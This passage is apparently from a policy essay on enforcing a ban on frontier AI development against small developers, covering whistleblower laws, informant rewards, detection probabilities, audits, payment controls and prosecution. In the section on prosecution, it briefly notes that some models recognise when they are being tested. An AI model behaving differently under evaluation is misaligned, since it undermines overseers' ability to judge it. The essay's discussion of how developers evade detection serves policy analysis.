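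Several states have made their own rules. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares those of Illinois and New York. Connecticut's are in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026).

| Rules | In force | Who has protection | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
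| EU | August 2026 | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Those under the AI Act |
| California, general labour law | Before 2026 | Employees who report a violation of law | All employers |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Also staff who handle critical safety risks, for reports of catastrophic danger | Above 10^26 operations |
| Connecticut | October 2026 | Much the same staff as in SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations |
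| Illinois | January 2027 | Staff who use a required anonymous channel | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |

California defines a catastrophic danger as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt. New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower provisions. The state's attorney general still asked anyone with inside knowledge of unsafe or illegal AI development to report it through an anonymous state portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

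Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for large companies. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two developers, OpenAI and xAI, that were publicly known to have used more than 10^26 operations, though the list has probably grown since. A small developer who modifies a published model using a thousandth of that computing power falls outside the special rules.

A ban would by itself protect any California employee who reported forbidden training, even at a firm of five people, because the training would be a violation of law. But that protection would help little in such a firm, because if the report is correct, the police will close the project and everyone will lose their job anyway. It also would not cover co-founders, volunteers or contractors. Organ sellers kept quiet partly because they had broken the law themselves. Members of a small AI team may have done so too, so an informant would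 need immunity as well as a protected job.

Rewarding informants might achieve more. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. That works because banks can pay very large fines. If a small developer has no assets beyond $500,000 worth of chips, an informant would get at most $150,000, and a government that wanted to offer more would have to use its own money. Scher also proposes asylum for informants and their families, which could matter to someone working in a country that tolerates the project.

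Informants also have to believe that someone will act on their report. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* cites a survey of employees at leading AI companies in which every respondent doubted that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who distrust the government may have been more likely to answer, but the unanimity is still discouraging. A clear ban would also help, because an official needs less expertise to see that someone has broken a rule than to judge whether a new model is dangerous.

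### Small teams with AI helpers

If each person who knows about a project has the same independent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report falls quickly as the group shrinks.

| People who know | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | almost 100% |

If 60 people each have a 5% chance of reporting, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. In a group of five, each person would need a 46% chance of reporting to give the same result. Five friends with a common cause are unlikely to decide independently, so the true chance of a report is probably lower than the table's figure. But more people may know than the team intends, including partners, former members and whoever sold them the chips.

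AI systems let a small team do more. Scher wrote in 2026 that human researchers were still important, but expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an international ban took effect. If each person had a 5% chance of reporting the work (q = 5%), and AI allowed five people to do the work of 60, the chance of a report would fall from 95% to 23%. A developer working alone would have no colleagues who could report them.

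However, a developer who uses AI helpers on a company's servers sends that company every request, so the company could become a witness. Many AI companies already screen requests for forbidden uses, and Scher thinks they could add AI research to the list without much trouble. If the company had a 50% chance of noticing and reporting a five-person project, the overall chance of a report would rise from 23% to 61%. But users can disguise their requests, and a developer who runs a published model on private chips avoids the screening.

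Much AI research also needs little hardware. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations. Eight H100s could do that many in about 35 hours, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. The finding probably overstates what a tiny team can achieve, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A group that wanted to reach the frontier with new methods would eventually have to test them on more chips, which others are more likely to notice.

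### A profession without licences

A surgeon who loses his licence can't work in a respectable hospital, and a geneticist usually needs an ethics committee's approval, a grant and a journal. An AI researcher can do without all of these, because no board can bar a programmer from working, the basic methods are public, anyone can post results online, and much of the money comes from private investors.

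A common employer is the closest substitute. A few companies employ many of the people with the skills to advance frontier AI. If those companies refused to hire anyone who had worked on a forbidden model, an offender might lose, say, $300,000 a year for ten years. The expected loss would exceed a gain of $300,000 if the chance of exposure was above 10%. But a ban on frontier research would also abolish many of the jobs that make this threat effective and leave skilled people looking for work.

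AI researchers also lack a shared norm to enforce. Most geneticists agreed in 2018 that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about risks, but they did not ask anyone to stop. The two companies were competing to build the models that a ban would cover.

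A violation is also harder to recognise in AI. A doctor knows whether he has transferred an edited embryo to a womb, but a better training method may help with weather forecasts as well as with a forbidden model. Scher deliberately leaves open which research governments should ban. Colleagues can't shun someone for breaking a rule if they can't tell what it forbids, so a norm would probably have to concern something definite, such as training above a fixed limit or publishing the weights of certain models.

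### Interviews, audits and searches

Only eight of the 28 methods that Scher examined are aimed at secret projects. Twelve are for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five are for chips that governments already monitor, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

A declared company might have to accept full-time auditors, like the inspectors who have worked at American nuclear power plants since 1978. It might also have to let an AI system check its code, or get at least five employees from different divisions to sign a statement that no banned research is going on. Scher admits that a highly competent violator could defeat these statements. A small developer in hiding would never declare itself, though auditors might still notice something if one of its members also worked at a declared company.

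Interviews could reach more people. Inspectors would ask researchers with the relevant skills what they had worked on since the ban began, perhaps with an official from each researcher's own country present. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. If governments listed 20,000 researchers and each interviewer saw 200 a year, 100 interviewers would be enough to interview them all every year.

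But guilty researchers can lie. Scher proposes work on lie detection. Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, but argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. When violators are rare, a weak signal would mostly prompt investigations of innocent people. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 were doing banned research, and interviewers grew suspicious of half of the violators and 5% of everyone else. They would then investigate ten violators and 999 innocent people.

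A self-taught newcomer might not be on the list. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. He also says that limits on human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

Searches would produce better evidence than interviews. Researchers usually keep notes and records of their experiments, and Scher suggests that an international judge could approve searches of their property and computers. The chemical weapons treaty allows inspections of any site in any member state at short notice, and that state has no right to refuse. No government has ever demanded one, so a power to search may be much weaker in practice than it looks in a treaty. Scher also warns that governments could abuse some of these methods to persecute political opponents or suppress legitimate research.

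A ban could slow AI research considerably even if the authorities caught few violators. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would reduce the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. At the slowest estimated rate of improvement, a model that now takes 10^26 operations would take 10^24 after 4.2 years. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the same reduction would take 42 years. Progress might well slow less, because the people who carried on would have AI helpers and would probably be the most determined. But a small developer depends heavily on methods that other people publish. Most of those people have careers and families, and a criminal law would probably stop many of them even if nobody interviewed them.

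### Would a taboo hold as it did for cloning?

Some supporters of a ban on very advanced AI expect people to obey it mainly because of a taboo. They argue that hardly anybody would want to build such a system, or help someone else build one, if people came to believe it would probably kill everyone. They point out that no human clone is known to have been born, even though the world has no police state to prevent it. They also argue that attitudes can change completely, since eugenics was once popular in polite society.

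Sceptics reply that demand for AI is far greater than demand for clones ever was. Rich companies are already trying hard to build more capable models, and a successful model could pay off much sooner than a cloned child. Each clone would need its own egg and pregnancy, whereas a developer who succeeds once can copy the model at almost no cost. Many people also find the idea of a cloned baby disgusting, but few feel that way about a chatbot they use every day.

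Two equally strong taboos can have different results if more groups want to break one than the other. Suppose a taboo stops 99 of every 100 groups that would otherwise try. If five groups would have tried to clone a child, there is a 95% chance that none of them does. If 1,000 groups would have tried to build a forbidden AI model, about ten still do. The cloning taboo has also never been tested against a technique that worked reliably.

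Supporters offer a partial answer: a ban would at first need to cover only large concentrations of chips, so a taboo would have years to develop before the limits affected ordinary computer owners. A taboo could plausibly prevent training from scratch, which takes many skilled people and a great deal of money, because a project could fail if enough people refused to take part. It seems much less likely to prevent the modification of a published model, since one person who rejects the taboo may be enough. Experts also disagree about whether advanced AI would be so dangerous, and the kind of disaster that might persuade the doubters is what the ban is meant to prevent.

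### Who pays for a small AI project

Israel reduced purchases of kidneys abroad by stopping insurers from paying for them. This worked because many patients could not afford the operation alone. A small developer who wanted to train a frontier model from scratch would also need outside money, because hardly anyone could pay for it alone. Venture capital funds and banks have lawyers who would notice that the business was illegal, and Scher expects investment to shrink as the legal and financial risks grow. Few such projects would get far without a backer who was also willing to break the law.

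Renting the chips to modify an existing model might cost only $56,000. A developer could pay that from savings, and the bank would see an ordinary cloud computing bill. Scher suggests that intelligence agencies search financial records for chip rentals and hiring, but a bill of that size would hardly stand out.

A developer who sells access to a model depends on more companies. Card networks and payment processors, which handle most customers' payments, could refuse the developer's business, and app stores could remove the product. Suppose a developer expects $2 million from subscriptions but would receive only $200,000, in cryptocurrency, if customers couldn't pay by card. The developer would lose money after spending $560,000 on computing for a new model, but would still be $144,000 ahead after spending $56,000 on modifying an old one.

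Insurers would have much less influence than they had in Israel. They paid for the forbidden operation there, whereas an AI developer would only buy insurance against claims for damages. A secretive group can go without it. A start-up might need a policy to satisfy its investors or business customers, but they could themselves refuse to deal with an illegal project.

Payment controls do little against someone who uses the model privately. He could use it to trade shares, write software for clients or break into other people's computers, and much of the money would look like ordinary income. Someone who gives the weights away for prestige or a cause has no income to block. So these controls would mainly affect start-ups that want investors and paying customers, and a start-up that has to advertise is already fairly easy to find.

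### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Current American laws on frontier models punish developers for failing to publish or report information. In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Connecticut's whistleblower rules set a maximum of $1,000 per violation. A ban on development would need a separate offence that prosecutors could prove.

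Model weights don't reveal how many operations went into training them, so investigators enforcing a limit on training compute would need rental bills, computer logs or a witness. A developer caught with a capable model could say he had downloaded it. Tests might show abilities that the permitted compute can't easily explain. Scher regards such results only as a reason to investigate further, because researchers can't yet reliably predict a model's abilities from what went into it, and some models recognise when they are being tested.

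Lawmakers could create an offence that is easier to prove, as India did when it made a missing ultrasound form a violation in itself. Owning an unregistered cluster or training a model without keeping logs could be a crime even if nobody proved what the chips had done. That would produce more convictions, but it would also convict some careless owners who had trained nothing dangerous. Undercover agents could also pose as sellers of computing time or as recruits, much as an FBI agent posed as a customer's relative in the Rosenbaum kidney case.

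A developer can use another country's laxer rules more easily than a doctor can. John Zhang had to send an embryo to Mexico, while a developer can rent chips abroad without leaving home. But police in his own country can still arrest him there if the ban covers what citizens do abroad. A ban is harder to enforce against a developer who emigrates to a country that tolerates the work.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips to countries that stayed outside it. Members would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent forbidden development in those countries. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to deal with a few uncooperative countries. Governments have not gone nearly that far over kidney clinics or cloning laboratories. They might do so over an AI project they thought could kill millions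 of people, but it is hard to imagine them threatening war over a five-person team whose intentions were unclear.

Even a quick arrest may come too late, because a published model keeps working after its developer goes to prison. By contrast, no more patients could have operations at the Medicus clinic once the police closed it. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Even before release, ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier in the run. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few people, the police might still stop them from spreading further.

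The law would therefore have to let the police intervene while a developer was still preparing. Connecticut's definition of a frontier developer already includes anyone doing business in the state who *intends* to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, though the state uses the definition only to protect employees. A criminal court would want evidence of that intention, such as a training plan and an order for chips. A small team that needed neither new chips nor outside money would leave very little evidence for the police to find before it finished training.

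### How many violations a ban can tolerate

A ban on buying organs can do a lot of good without stopping every purchase, because each one it prevents spares a seller an operation. A ban on AI models that could cause a global catastrophe may have to prevent every violation. Scher and colleagues write that the creation of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast this with the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which has lasted although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them.

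This standard is extremely hard to meet. If there are 100 serious attempts over the life of a ban, and the authorities have a 99% chance of stopping each one, they have only a 37% chance of stopping all 100. To have a 95% chance of stopping them all, they would need about a 99.95% chance of stopping each one. No government has come close to that success rate in enforcing bans on organ sales, fetal sex tests or methamphetamine.

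There is a good case that the standard is too strict a test of whether enforcement is worthwhile, because most violations would not create a superintelligence. A group that modified a published model slightly beyond the legal limit would break the ban but probably endanger nobody outside its reach. If only 1% of the attempts that got past the authorities led to a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe over the 100 attempts would be about 1%, compared with 63% if every attempt that got past them did.

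Delaying a catastrophic violation is valuable too. If enforcement cut the yearly chance of one from 20% to 2%, the chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from 11% to 82%. Researchers could use those years to learn how to make such systems safe. Both rates would fail a standard of perfection, because a violation would almost certainly happen eventually at either. That standard can also be used to justify nearly any search or surveillance, which makes the abuses Scher worries about more likely.

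The best reason for strictness, which Barnett gives, is that nobody knows how to tell in advance which model will be dangerous. Governments may learn only afterwards that they have passed a point of no return, so Barnett recommends acting early. This supports setting limits well below the level that seems dangerous, so that a small developer who breaks them is still far from being able to do irreversible harm. The margin would have to be wide, because a published model gives the next violator a more advanced starting point.
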